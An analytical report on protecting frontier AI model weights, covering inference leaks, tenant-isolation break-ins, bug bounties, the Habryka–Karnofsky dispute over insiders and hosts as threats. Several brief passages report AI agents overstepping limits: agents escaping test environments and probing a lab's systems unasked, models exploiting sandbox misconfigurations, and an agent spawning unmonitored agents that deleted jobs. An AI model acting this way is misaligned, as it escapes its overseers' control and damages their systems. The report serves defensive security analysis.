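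The first group had written a single block for the placeholder. The second group read all the blocks reserved for the original prompt, and the rest still held numbers from earlier requests. The model processed these numbers as part of its prompt and generated a fluent reply. The customer received someone else's text with a success code.

Cloudflare's tests missed the problem because they checked whether replies arrived and how fast, but not whether the replies were correct. Another SGLang user had reported the bug on July 6, seven weeks before the launch, but saw only nonsense in the output and did not recognize it as a leak.

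Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security firm Knostic, reported the leak to Cloudflare on September 8. According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), the company declared an incident the next day, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes, withdrew the model and restored a repaired version less than six hours later. It enlarged the cache to about twice the longest permitted prompt and now compares the cache size with the prompt limit before launching a model. Its public status page described the episode that day as "increased errors", and the full explanation followed almost seven weeks later.

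Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug on purpose, and the affected requests looked like ordinary use of long prompts. But anyone who noticed the pattern could have exploited the bug without hostile code, by sending overlong prompts and collecting the replies. They could not have chosen whose text they received.

The leak could not have exposed the weights in the same way. They sit in a different part of GPU memory, and the faulty requests read only blocks reserved for the cache. The model then turned what it found there into words, so customers never received raw data from memory. Copying weights would take a flaw that both reads the right memory and sends out the numbers unchanged. (GLM-5.3's weights are public anyway.)

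SGLang's developers have since described a wider class of related bugs. If a user cancels a request while the first group is still sending its cache, the remaining data can arrive after the program has given that memory to someone else. Cornelißen reports that this affected systems that split the work this way, under default settings, from early 2025 onward. A checksum can detect some of these errors, but it slows the system and is off by default.

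Labs have mixed up their own users' data as well. According to cside, a company that sells browser security, a 2023 bug in open-source software at OpenAI exposed limited billing data for 1.2 percent of ChatGPT Plus subscribers. The company also says that the Claude API appears to have returned replies meant for other users for a few hours on June 5, 2026, but this is unconfirmed. VPN Central's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* notes that Anthropic's incident report described elevated errors and did not mention exposed data. Cloudflare's first notice was just as bland, so the wording of a status report is weak evidence for or against a leak.

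### How other people's code gets closer to the weights

A flaw in the serving software can undo the labs' biggest advantage by letting an outsider run code on the server that holds the model. NEAR AI, a company that serves openly available models, describes such an attack in its *Security Incident Report* (2026). On November 8, 2026, an intruder exploited another flaw in SGLang to run code on one server, and from there reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents.

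The intruder could also have watched requests on the first server, including those that NEAR AI was processing with confidential computing. Confidential computing is meant to keep out the operator and the host, but the intruder was inside the software it protects. For the same reason, they could probably have read any weights loaded there. The report omits how they delivered the attack, so it is unclear whether an ordinary customer request would have been enough.

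Frontier labs may not use SGLang for their best models. LMSYS's *SGLang Summit 2026* lists Google, Meta, AWS and Microsoft AI among its sponsors, but a sponsor might use SGLang only for research or for openly available models. A lab that writes its own serving software avoids SGLang's published flaws, but its software will have other flaws, and fewer outsiders will be looking for them. Bedrock uses one engine to serve several labs' models, so a single flaw could put all of those labs' weights at risk. Separate accounts limit what a stolen credential can open, but they may all run the same faulty software.

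*Code-execution tools.* Labs increasingly run code for their users. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* advertises code execution and agents that customers can deploy at scale, and OpenAI and Google sell similar tools. A user can ask the model to write and run a program of the user's choosing on a machine that the lab or a supplier controls.

A program that sorts a spreadsheet needs no GPU, so the lab can run it on a separate machine from the weights and delete everything afterwards. This is less dangerous than running a customer's program beside the weights, because someone who escaped would still find other customers' files and programs, but no model. The remaining risk lies in the connections between the two systems, since the model has to send programs out and get results back. Wiz's first break-in at Replicate used a connection of this kind.

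*Customer fine-tuning.* When a customer fine-tunes a model on Bedrock, AWS creates a private copy for that customer. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, the customer can encrypt the resulting files with a key it controls and later withdraw Bedrock's access to that key.

Fine-tuning therefore adds files and permissions to protect. Customers supply no code, but the training software still has to open their files, and files were enough to get OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. The tuned model may itself be a target, like the adapters that Unit 42 copied on Vertex AI.

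*The labs' own agents.* Labs let their models write and run huge numbers of programs during training and testing, often on tasks that involve breaking into computers. OpenAI says the agents that reached its research computers in July 2026 did not affect its products. But labs also develop unreleased models on their research systems, and a thief might want those more than any model already on sale.

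## How far the public findings generalize

The case for worrying about the major labs is inferred from other companies' failures. Many of the AI platforms that researchers tested failed to keep their tenants apart because they run strangers' code, share credentials and grow fast, all of which are built into the business. The labs' systems operate under the same conditions, so they can probably be broken in the same way.

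Wiz wrote in 2024 that its findings "are not unique to Hugging Face" and that many AI platforms would have the same trouble, because they run customers' code and handle large amounts of data while growing faster than any industry before them. Wiz offered this as a belief, but it had already reported its first break-in at Replicate. It had also seen the insecure default that helped it at Hugging Face so often that it had included the technique in a public hacking game. Wiz later broke into SAP and DigitalOcean too. All four companies run code that customers supply, so Wiz's claim has good support for platforms of that kind. The claim does not cover a lab that serves only its own models.

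### Many of the tested platforms failed

The break-ins prove that such failures happen but not how often, because Wiz's reports describe its successes without counting its attempts. Its four successes could have come from four attempts or from forty.

Researchers also choose where to look. A security firm gains most from breaking into a well-known platform, and it needs a starting point, usually a service that accepts a customer's code. A lab that offers only a text interface is a less promising target whether or not it is more secure. Failed attempts also rarely become reports. Wiz called the environment of finished Spaces apps at Hugging Face "quite restrictive and isolated", but it probably would not have published that observation if it had not gone on to find the open registry.

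The audit of 25 GPU clouds avoids some of this bias, because the testers examined the clusters that providers gave them rather than picking the weakest. But the providers had agreed to take part, and the audit gives no count of failures, so it doesn't provide a failure rate either.

Other biases make the platforms look safer than they were. Nanos and colleagues used only publicly known flaws, and Wiz's researchers generally stopped before opening other customers' files. A thief with more time and no such restraint would probably have gotten further on the same machines.

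Several unrelated companies, running different kinds of platform, had serious isolation failures between 2024 and 2026. This supports a modest version of the premise, but no one can calculate a failure rate from it.

### They failed for reasons built into the business

Hosting platforms are in the business of running strangers' code, so they cannot stop doing it. Wiz got in by running its own code in every one of its cases, but that evidence is partly circular because Wiz went looking for places to run it. Researchers who start as customers will mostly find the flaws that customers can reach.

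Platforms choose whether to share credentials. Sharing saves money, but a platform can limit what each credential can access, as Hugging Face had done on the cluster that rejected the agents' broader requests in 2026. CoreWeave avoids much of the problem by never putting two customers on one server.

Fast growth is the weakest of the three explanations. SAP is an old company, and so was Microsoft in 2021, when its container service was running software with a flaw that had been public for two years. CoreWeave has grown fast but separates its customers better than most. Wiz could reply that SAP AI Core was a young product. There is also one direct example of haste, the GPU cloud that left out a security key in its rush to hand over machines. But no one has compared fast-growing platforms with slow-growing ones, so the failures attributed to growth may be due to ordinary carelessness.

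### The labs' systems share those reasons

The labs mostly do not run customers' programs alongside their weights, so the cause with the strongest evidence mostly does not apply to them, but the other two causes have occurred at the labs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company concluded its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Its internal use of AI agents had outgrown its usual access controls, and it kept adding new infrastructure. Anthropic then reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data, retired some shared internal services, and made its services verify each other's identity before communicating. These repairs suggest that Anthropic had weaknesses of the same general kind as those in Replicate's queue and Hugging Face's registry, although it did not say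 whether any of them could be used to reach the weights.

Growth in computing capacity will probably keep causing security problems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, reports that Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect, partly because new capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies.

The labs have more resources for security than most of the GPU clouds in the audit. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while most of the clouds did not track security bulletins automatically. But OpenAI's resources did not keep its agents inside their test environment in July 2026. Anthropic admitted after its own incidents that summer that its safety tests had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

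Those were test systems, and a lab may guard its weights more carefully. Anthropic says it has typically kept training and testing separate from its production systems. When it reviewed recent tests run with its own sandbox tools, it found misconfigurations that its models had used, but no case of a model breaking out.

### So the labs' systems are probably breakable in the same way

The finding that AI platforms can be breached is the easiest to generalize. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that stopping state attackers who can chain together unknown flaws would take more investment in security than it had made. In August, according to rud.is, it added that no frontier developer meets that standard.

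"In the same way" is harder to defend, because a lab's user must first find a flaw that lets them run a program at all. Suppose an intruder with a program running inside either kind of system has a 90 percent chance of reaching the weights. If only one capable intruder in ten can get a program running at the lab, the chance of success falls from 90 percent to 9. These numbers are invented, and a lab attracts better attackers than a small platform does, which would raise the 9 percent figure, but the extra step still matters even if everything behind it is just as weak.

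The known escapes are therefore better evidence of what an intruder could do after getting into a lab's systems than of how likely anyone is to get in. Even this conclusion is open to objection, because nobody has publicly described reaching a frontier model's weights through another customer's account. The strength of that objection depends on who has been allowed to try and what they would have been able to publish.

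### What outsiders may test at the labs

All three of the largest labs pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Anthropic's policy, dated May 7, 2026, covers flaws in its "infrastructure and code". It doesn't mention tenant isolation or weights, but it seems to let researchers test the boundary between two of their own accounts, as the GPU cloud testers did. It forbids attacks on anyone else's account.

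It also forbids researchers from going further than they need to prove that a flaw exists. At Hugging Face, Wiz went on from its first container to list the cluster's workloads and read secrets. A researcher who reached a container in Anthropic's systems might have to stop there, and the public would not learn whether the researcher could have reached any weights.

Anthropic generally pays nothing for attacks that involve insiders or physical intrusion, or for a widely publicized flaw whose patch is less than 30 days old. The last exclusion is reasonable while the company is installing the patch, but it removes the reward for checking for the flaw during the weeks when a flaw in shared software is most dangerous.

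In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI raised its top bug bounty reward from $20,000 to $100,000. Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* quotes the program's rules for the tool that runs Python code for ChatGPT users. Running code inside the tool's sandbox earns nothing, because that is what the tool is for, but OpenAI accepts reports of code that ran outside the sandbox if the researcher supplies proof. OpenAI (2026) directs researchers to the same program if they find a way to reach data beyond their permissions. An escape from one customer's environment into another's would presumably qualify.

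Google (2023) treats the theft of a confidential model's exact weights as a reportable flaw. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists a reward of at most $5,000 for this, compared with up to $20,000 for making one of Google's main AI products take harmful actions. Google pays much more for breaks in its underlying infrastructure, such as the roughly $150,000 rewards for *StubZero* and the processor leak, so a researcher who reached weights that way would probably earn more.

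Outsiders can thus test tenant isolation at the labs, within limits, but they have to start from the public interfaces. None of these programs gives a researcher code already running on a serving machine.

Hired testers can start from deeper inside a system. OpenAI says the security firm SpecterOps continuously simulates attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. Anthropic hires testers to look for weaknesses in the protection of its weights, and it requires the companies that host its models to separate them from other workloads and run their own penetration tests. Neither lab says in these documents what the testers found. The August report does give the outcome of a test of a different defense, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed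 some of them.

### What silence proves

Suppose researchers ran 25 independent tests on systems of one kind and broke into none. If each test had a probability *p* of success, the chance of 25 unsuccessful tests would be (1 − *p*)²⁵, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 11 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the true success rate could therefore be as high as about 11 percent.

There are far fewer major labs than that. One clean test each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 independent clean tests. Repeated tests by the same firm using the same methods count for less.

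No one outside the labs knows how many tests have taken place, so it helps to work from the public silence directly. Let *b* be the belief, before considering the silence, that a lab's serving system has a serious isolation flaw. Let *q* be the probability that such a flaw would by now have become public. If nothing has become public, the belief should change to

*b*(1 − *q*) / (*b*(1 − *q*) + 1 − *b*).

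The numerator is the chance that a flaw exists and has stayed hidden, and the denominator is that chance plus the chance that there is no flaw.

| Belief before | After silence, if *q* = 0.1 | If *q* = 0.5 | If *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 29% |

How much the absence of public reports should reassure someone depends mostly on *q*, the probability that a flaw of this kind becomes public. Someone who starts out thinking a platform is 50 percent likely to have such a flaw should barely change that estimate if *q* is low, but should lower it a lot if *q* is close to 1.

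*q* may be high for a flaw that shows one user another's text. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and any of them could notice a stranger's words in a reply. Far fewer people could have noticed the 2026 leak from Cloudflare's Workers AI, but an outsider reported it on September 8, 12 days after it began.

For a flaw deeper in a serving system, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that someone capable tests the relevant boundary, a 40 percent chance that they find the flaw, and a 50 percent chance that the finding becomes public. Multiplying these gives a *q* of 0.1. The inputs are guesses, but there is some evidence for the last one. Software companies usually record a flaw in the public CVE catalog, but OpenAI (2025) says that it will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues" and will not assign one for a misconfiguration. The policy is reasonable because customers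 have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs its own servers, but it means that a repaired isolation flaw at OpenAI may never enter the catalog. Microsoft, by contrast, chose to publish entries for flaws in Azure OpenAI that it had already fixed.

Anthropic and OpenAI both support publishing a flaw once it is fixed, but ask researchers to stay quiet until then. When an employee or a hired tester finds a flaw, there is no outside researcher to publish it.

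The labs do disclose some incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic included in its August 2026 report. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They took no weights. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip, after the contractors' access had been open for several weeks. Even a lab that is willing to disclose incidents cannot report an intrusion it never noticed.

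For flaws inside the serving systems, *q* is probably closer to 0.1 than to 0.9. If so, the lack of public reports gives little reason for confidence in the labs, though it isn't evidence against them either.

### What carries over to the labs

Some findings depend on how one company had set up its machines. Others concern software or design habits that many companies share.

| Finding | How well it carries over | Why |
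|---|---|---|
| Flaws in shared software | Well, wherever a lab runs the software | One NVIDIA flaw let Ben-Sasson and Riancho into both Replicate and DigitalOcean |
| The weakness of a single boundary | Well | Different boundaries failed on different platforms, and in the labs' own test systems |
| Credentials that open too much | Fairly well | OpenAI's research systems had one, but permissions differ from system to system |
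| A particular misconfiguration | Badly | It belongs to one operator, who has usually fixed it |
| A rate of failure | Badly | Nobody has counted the attempts, and the labs' systems differ from those tested |

The flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit are the clearest example of a public finding that generalizes, because a lab that ran the toolkit would have had them too. The risk they posed there would have depended on who could supply container images, which in a lab is mainly its own staff and automated systems.

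The insecure default at Hugging Face falls somewhere in between. It came with Amazon's Kubernetes service, so other companies that used the service could easily have had it too. But changing the settings removes it, and a security team that has read Wiz's report knows to check for it.

The advice against relying on a single boundary generalizes best, because it holds whichever boundary fails next. Wiz drew that lesson from containers and SemiAnalysis from GPU clouds, and Anthropic reached it separately after its own tests went wrong.

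### Flaws that AI finds

Most of the public evidence dates from before AI models could search for software flaws on a large scale. If models now find many more flaws, a lab's software may be easier to break than that evidence suggests.

Nanos and colleagues looked for this effect and mostly did not find it. They counted the flaws published each quarter in NVIDIA's GPU driver and CUDA software, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, all of which GPU clouds depend on. The counts showed no clear change up to August 2026. For the Linux kernel, August was on course to have the most published flaws of any month since the project began issuing its own CVE entries, but June had been about average.

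One exception was Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing critical software. Its members' published flaws rose significantly more from a year earlier than those of similar organizations outside it, though members also have a reason to advertise their fixes. Published flaws in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software rose too, but Nanos and colleagues thought heavier use and faster change were a simpler explanation. They had also run many other comparisons that showed nothing, and with enough comparisons a few will look significant by chance.

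Figures from later in the year suggest otherwise. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The total covers all kinds of software, so it does not overturn the result for those five programs, but it makes a general claim of "no effect" hard to defend. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent.

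Published counts also lag behind discovery. Anthropic (2026) uses Claude to search open-source software and withholds the details of each flaw while maintainers work on a fix. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 of these flaws as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Nanos and colleagues had suspected such a backlog in August. They quote Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, as saying that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret," meaning that other people's models can find the same flaws.

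The catalog may never show the effect for a lab's serving system, because OpenAI keeps most server-side flaws out of it. Two cases are more informative than the counts. Google's Chrome team, working with AI agents, described a flaw that had let code escape the browser's sandbox for 13 years. Chrome is among the most closely examined programs, so years without a reported break are weaker evidence of a sound boundary than they seemed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in a lab's own systems, although no one had asked them to attack those systems.

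Both cases raise the probability that a lab's serving system contains a flaw that someone could now find. Labs can also search for these flaws, using better models than most attackers have. Anthropic has unreleased models try to escape from its virtual machines, then patches the flaws they find. This may lower the risk considerably, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

The effect on shared software is easier to judge. A new model usually reaches the public all at once, so several people may use it to find the same flaw within days of each other. Many of the GPU clouds in the audit install patches monthly or less often.

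## Whether the hosting company must be trusted

A tenant who wants another customer's weights has to break through a boundary that the host maintains, but the host's own staff are already past it. Depending on their jobs, they can enter the building, remove a drive from a server, change the hypervisor or decide which machine a customer gets. Even if Alder finds a platform that keeps all its tenants apart, the platform's administrators may still be able to read Alder's hospital-scan model.

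An outsider who steals an administrator's login, or who escapes from a container and takes over the control plane, can do much of what the administrator could. The owner of the weights therefore has to consider dishonest employees, a dishonest company, and an honest company that someone has broken into.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes by the skill, money and time they can put into one operation, and defines a security level for each class. A system at a given level should be able to stop most attacks by the corresponding class and weaker ones.

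| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, corporate spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
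| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Hosts are hard to place on this scale. A technician acting alone has almost no budget but already has access to the building, which is presumably why RAND ranks insiders alongside criminal groups. A company such as Amazon or Microsoft could easily pay for an operation as large as those RAND associates with states, and it would not need to break in.

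### Habryka's argument

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. He started from the premise that weights are no more secure than the companies whose computers hold them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force at the time, set a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for the company's more dangerous models. Under ASL-3, the weights should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. Those attackers included corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.

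Habryka noted that Claude was available in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, and that Microsoft had just announced it would offer Claude too. He inferred that copies of the weights were in many ordinary data centers belonging to all three companies. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's staff could get physical access to a server holding Claude and falsify the records of who had been there. A competent team could then extract the weights. Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably not protected against an attacker it had promised to stop.

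The claim about where the weights are is well supported. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services among those that serve its main commercial models. The report doesn't give the number of data centers, which may be smaller than the number of regions because a cloud can accept a request in one region and process it in another.

The claim about extracting the weights is harder to check. Habryka cited the design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic and said that most of the protections it recommends were not standard practice in data centers. That is a reasonable inference about data centers in general, but Anthropic's contracts are private, and the machines that run Claude may have protections that ordinary ones lack.

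Habryka also considered an exception in the policy for about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the ability to chain together unknown flaws. He thought it did not apply, because someone who can walk up to the server doesn't need an unknown flaw. He also thought that if Amazon and Google counted as such groups, far more than ten companies would.

In a postscript, he guessed that the Microsoft deal had made the problem much worse, because Microsoft's data centers had a reputation for weaker security. He said he was not confident of this, and he gave no specific evidence. (The Entra ID flaw that Mollema had found four months earlier was in Microsoft's identity system rather than its buildings.)

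### Who counts as an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it ran its models, including on cloud platforms. He agreed that an exception for cloud platforms would have broken the policy, but said Anthropic had made none. He would not discuss particular partners.

Habryka asked whether this meant the hosts could not extract the weights even if their executives wanted to. According to Habryka, Clinton answered privately by pointing to a May 14, 2025 change to the policy, in which Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said publicly that this change put Habryka's scenario outside the policy.

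The two replies are compatible because Anthropic can apply the same standard in every cloud even if that standard doesn't cover the attacker Habryka had in mind. But this defense works only if a host's employees and executives count as insiders.

The policy defined a sophisticated insider as an insider who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or who can request temporary access. It did not define "insider" itself. Karnofsky read the word as covering anyone with authorized access, and found a definition closer to that reading on the website of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took it to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when readers would have expected 50 to 100. He said it would also let Anthropic send unencrypted weights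 to the head of a rival company without breaking the policy, as long as the rival promised not to use them.

Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the hosts had authorized access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the policy referred to access to the *systems*, which a data-center manager has even without permission to read the weights. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights and didn't know why the policy used the other wording.

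This concession weakened Anthropic's defense. If only people with permission to read the weights are sophisticated insiders, then a technician who can reach the server but lacks that permission is an attacker whom ASL-3 is supposed to stop. Karnofsky accepted this. He guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to copy the weights, and he had the impression that Anthropic met its standard, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners. Habryka still thought that many of them could copy the weights. Neither had evidence to settle the matter, and Anthropic has not published any.

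The policy's history supports Habryka on the meaning of the word. Anthropic explained the May 2025 change by saying that a "relatively small number of employees" might be able to steal a model, but that this did not significantly affect the risk. It was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards to make weapons, and it thought they were more likely to do this by bypassing the safeguards than through theft. If Anthropic had meant to exclude the staff of three of the world's largest companies, it would probably have mentioned them.

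Habryka suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for major hosts, choose another word or define "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but in the accompanying risk report it still excludes insiders with lasting access to "systems that process model weights" and doesn't specify whether a host's technician is one.

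### Whether a host would steal a rival's model

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop models that compete with Claude. Habryka thought there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year.

Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. In an exchange that Habryka copied into the LessWrong discussion, the entrepreneur Max Hodak put the chance that Microsoft had such a team at about zero. He reasoned that the theft would be a felony, executives could go to prison, and the damage to the company would far exceed any gain.

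Habryka replied that the calculation could change. He imagined a case where 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Claude made that 10 percent more likely, and the chance of getting caught was below 10 percent. If we read "10 percent more likely" as ten percentage points, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent of the company's value. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the theft would benefit shareholders only if getting caught cost them less than 30 percent of that value.

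Those numbers make theft look less absurd than Hodak suggested, but they don't include the executives' own interests. An executive who orders the theft risks prison and receives only a small part of the gain. Habryka replied with the example of Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests for what he considered a smaller gain.

A theft ordered by a host's leadership seems unlikely. But Anthropic's policy listed the kinds of attacker it would stop, however weak their motive, and Habryka wrote that he cared less about the theft itself than about whether the policy meant anything. An owner deciding where to put its weights cares more about the theft, so the hosts' reluctance to commit a felony is real protection.

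### What Anthropic says now

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026. According to rud.is, the security measures in its appendix on model weights are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of unknown flaws. The February report had the same scope.

The target is close to RAND's SL3 but leaves out some of the insiders that SL3 includes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), criticizes Anthropic for keeping this target while it holds Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than the ones it sells. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has no current plans to release the model. Keeping a model internal should reduce the number of hosts, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't need a copy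 to serve their customers, though it does not remove the hosts whose machines Anthropic rents for its own work.

Both reports list the same ten controls, which the February report describes in more detail. Anthropic doesn't assess them against a dishonest host, so the last column below is an inference from how each control works.

| Control | What it does | Effect on someone with the host's powers |
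|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down large transfers and make them easier to notice | Some, unless the thief controls the network or carries out a drive |
| Two-person approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights | Little, because the host's own tools don't ask Anthropic |
| Approved software only | Blocks other programs on employees' devices | None |
| Hardware security keys | Stop fake login pages from capturing employees' credentials | None |
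| Approved devices only | Let only Anthropic's devices log in to systems with weights | Little against physical access |
| Storage restrictions | Keep weights from being saved outside Anthropic's storage | Little, because the cloud's own software enforces them |
| Hourly logins | Limit how long a stolen privileged login works | None on the host's own accounts |
| Network segmentation | Slows an intruder moving from less sensitive systems | Little, if the host controls the network |
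| Central monitoring | Looks for suspicious patterns across Anthropic's systems | Some, if the theft appears in records Anthropic receives |
| Network location rules | Reject valid credentials used from unapproved places | Little, because the cloud's own software enforces them |

Most of these measures protect against outsiders who steal an employee's password and against employees who act alone. Those are probably the most common threats, and an intruder on a small platform would have met few such obstacles. But a cloud provider that enforces Anthropic's rules can also stop enforcing them.

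The list may not be complete, since Anthropic calls these its "notable" controls and the February report says that its security program also considers physical attacks and break-ins at the cloud. In 2024, Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights as bait that would set off an alarm if touched. That could catch even a host's technician, if they could not tell the fake files from the real ones.

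Anthropic's August report also redacts caveats on six of the ten controls and doesn't identify which six, according to rud.is. The February report had only one marked redaction in the list, in the entry on two-person approval. A new rule from July requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions, but Anthropic says the February report already complied, so the rule doesn't explain the increase. The caveats could describe minor exceptions or serious gaps. Anthropic would have good reason to withhold a serious gap, since publishing it would help attackers, but the redactions leave readers unable to tell how strong the controls are.

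The August report describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company wasn't logging, set an AI agent to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started others, which also ran outside the company's monitoring. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. If a lab can miss programs that its own employee started, it will find it even harder to notice what a host's employee does with tools that report to the host.

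Outside reviewers could examine the withheld caveats. Under the policy, they see a nearly unredacted risk report and publish their opinion of it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can ask for such a review. Mowshowitz noted in August that the Trust had not asked for one for this report.

### The gap between the plan and the recommendation

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the policy has instead separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July.

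| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for every frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | At least ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research into much stronger security, and logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access |

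In the lower two rows, Anthropic recommends stopping attackers that it doesn't promise to stop itself. It argues that if one lab paused alone, competitors with weaker protections would take the lead. That may be right as a strategy, but it doesn't make the weights safer from state attackers.

The recommended security level may be too low. For models that can automate research, Anthropic wants protection even against teams backed by top-tier states, and expects this to take roughly SL4. But SL4 covers only those states' routine operations. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, raised the same objection to an earlier Anthropic plan. The commenter argued that a state would make stealing such a model a top priority, and SL5 is the level meant for top-priority operations.

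For these models, the policy also recommends restricting insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". "Insiders" here seems to mean employees and contractors, which is again closer to Habryka's reading than to Karnofsky's.

According to the policy, companies that accept credible industry-wide safety rules would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. Google and Microsoft could then host a competitor's model without counting as potential thieves. The policy presents such rules as a goal, so for now a model's owner has to rely on contracts, the law and the host's reputation.

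### More hosts, and intruders with a host's powers

According to rud.is, the August report gives three reasons why weights will become harder to protect. Anthropic keeps adding providers, and their security is uneven. Attackers gain from better AI models faster than defenders improve their security. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison as labs make it harder to misuse a model or train an imitation on its replies.

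The effect of adding hosts is easy to underestimate. If a thief needs only one copy, and the chance of a successful theft in a year is *p*₁ at one host, *p*₂ at another and so on, the chance of losing the weights somewhere is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

as long as the hosts fail independently. To take invented figures, suppose a lab uses four hosts with a 2 percent chance each. The total is 7.8 percent. A fifth host with a 10 percent chance raises it to 17 percent, even if that host runs only a small share of the lab's work.

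OpenAI faces the same problem with its several suppliers. Google largely avoids it for Gemini, but still has to guard against its own staff and anyone who takes over their accounts.

An intruder who has taken over a host's systems is probably more dangerous than a host that decides to steal. Fear of prison restrains an executive at Microsoft but does little to deter a foreign hacking group, which also isn't bound by a contract with the host. The argument about insiders doesn't help either, because a stranger using a stolen administrator's account isn't an insider by any definition. In its standard, Anthropic promises protection against intruders who work for criminal groups, but not against those a state sends with a new chain of flaws to exploit.

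Habryka's premise that weights are at most as secure as their host holds only while the host can read the weights. Until the owner can prevent that by technical means, it has to trust the host to be honest and able to keep intruders out.

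## Protecting weights from other tenants and from the host

An owner can use technical protections so that it has to trust fewer people. The first two protections below keep out only other tenants, while the last two are designed to keep out the host as well.

| Protection | Whom it should keep out | Whom the owner still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine or sandboxed kernel | Other tenants on the same server | The host, and the makers of the software that separates tenants |
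| Dedicated server | The same tenants, even if that software has a flaw | The host, including everything it shares between servers |
| Confidential computing | The host's administrators and software | The chip makers, the authors of the code inside, whoever controls the key, and anyone who can touch the hardware |
| Secure inference data center | The most capable states | The people who design, build and supply it |

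### A second barrier around each container

A platform can put each customer's container inside its own virtual machine. If Birch, the chatbot start-up, broke out of its container, it would control only a kernel that no one else uses. It would need a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach Alder's hospital-scan model. In the 2026 audit of GPU clouds, such virtual machines confined the testers' attack on NVIDIA's container toolkit.

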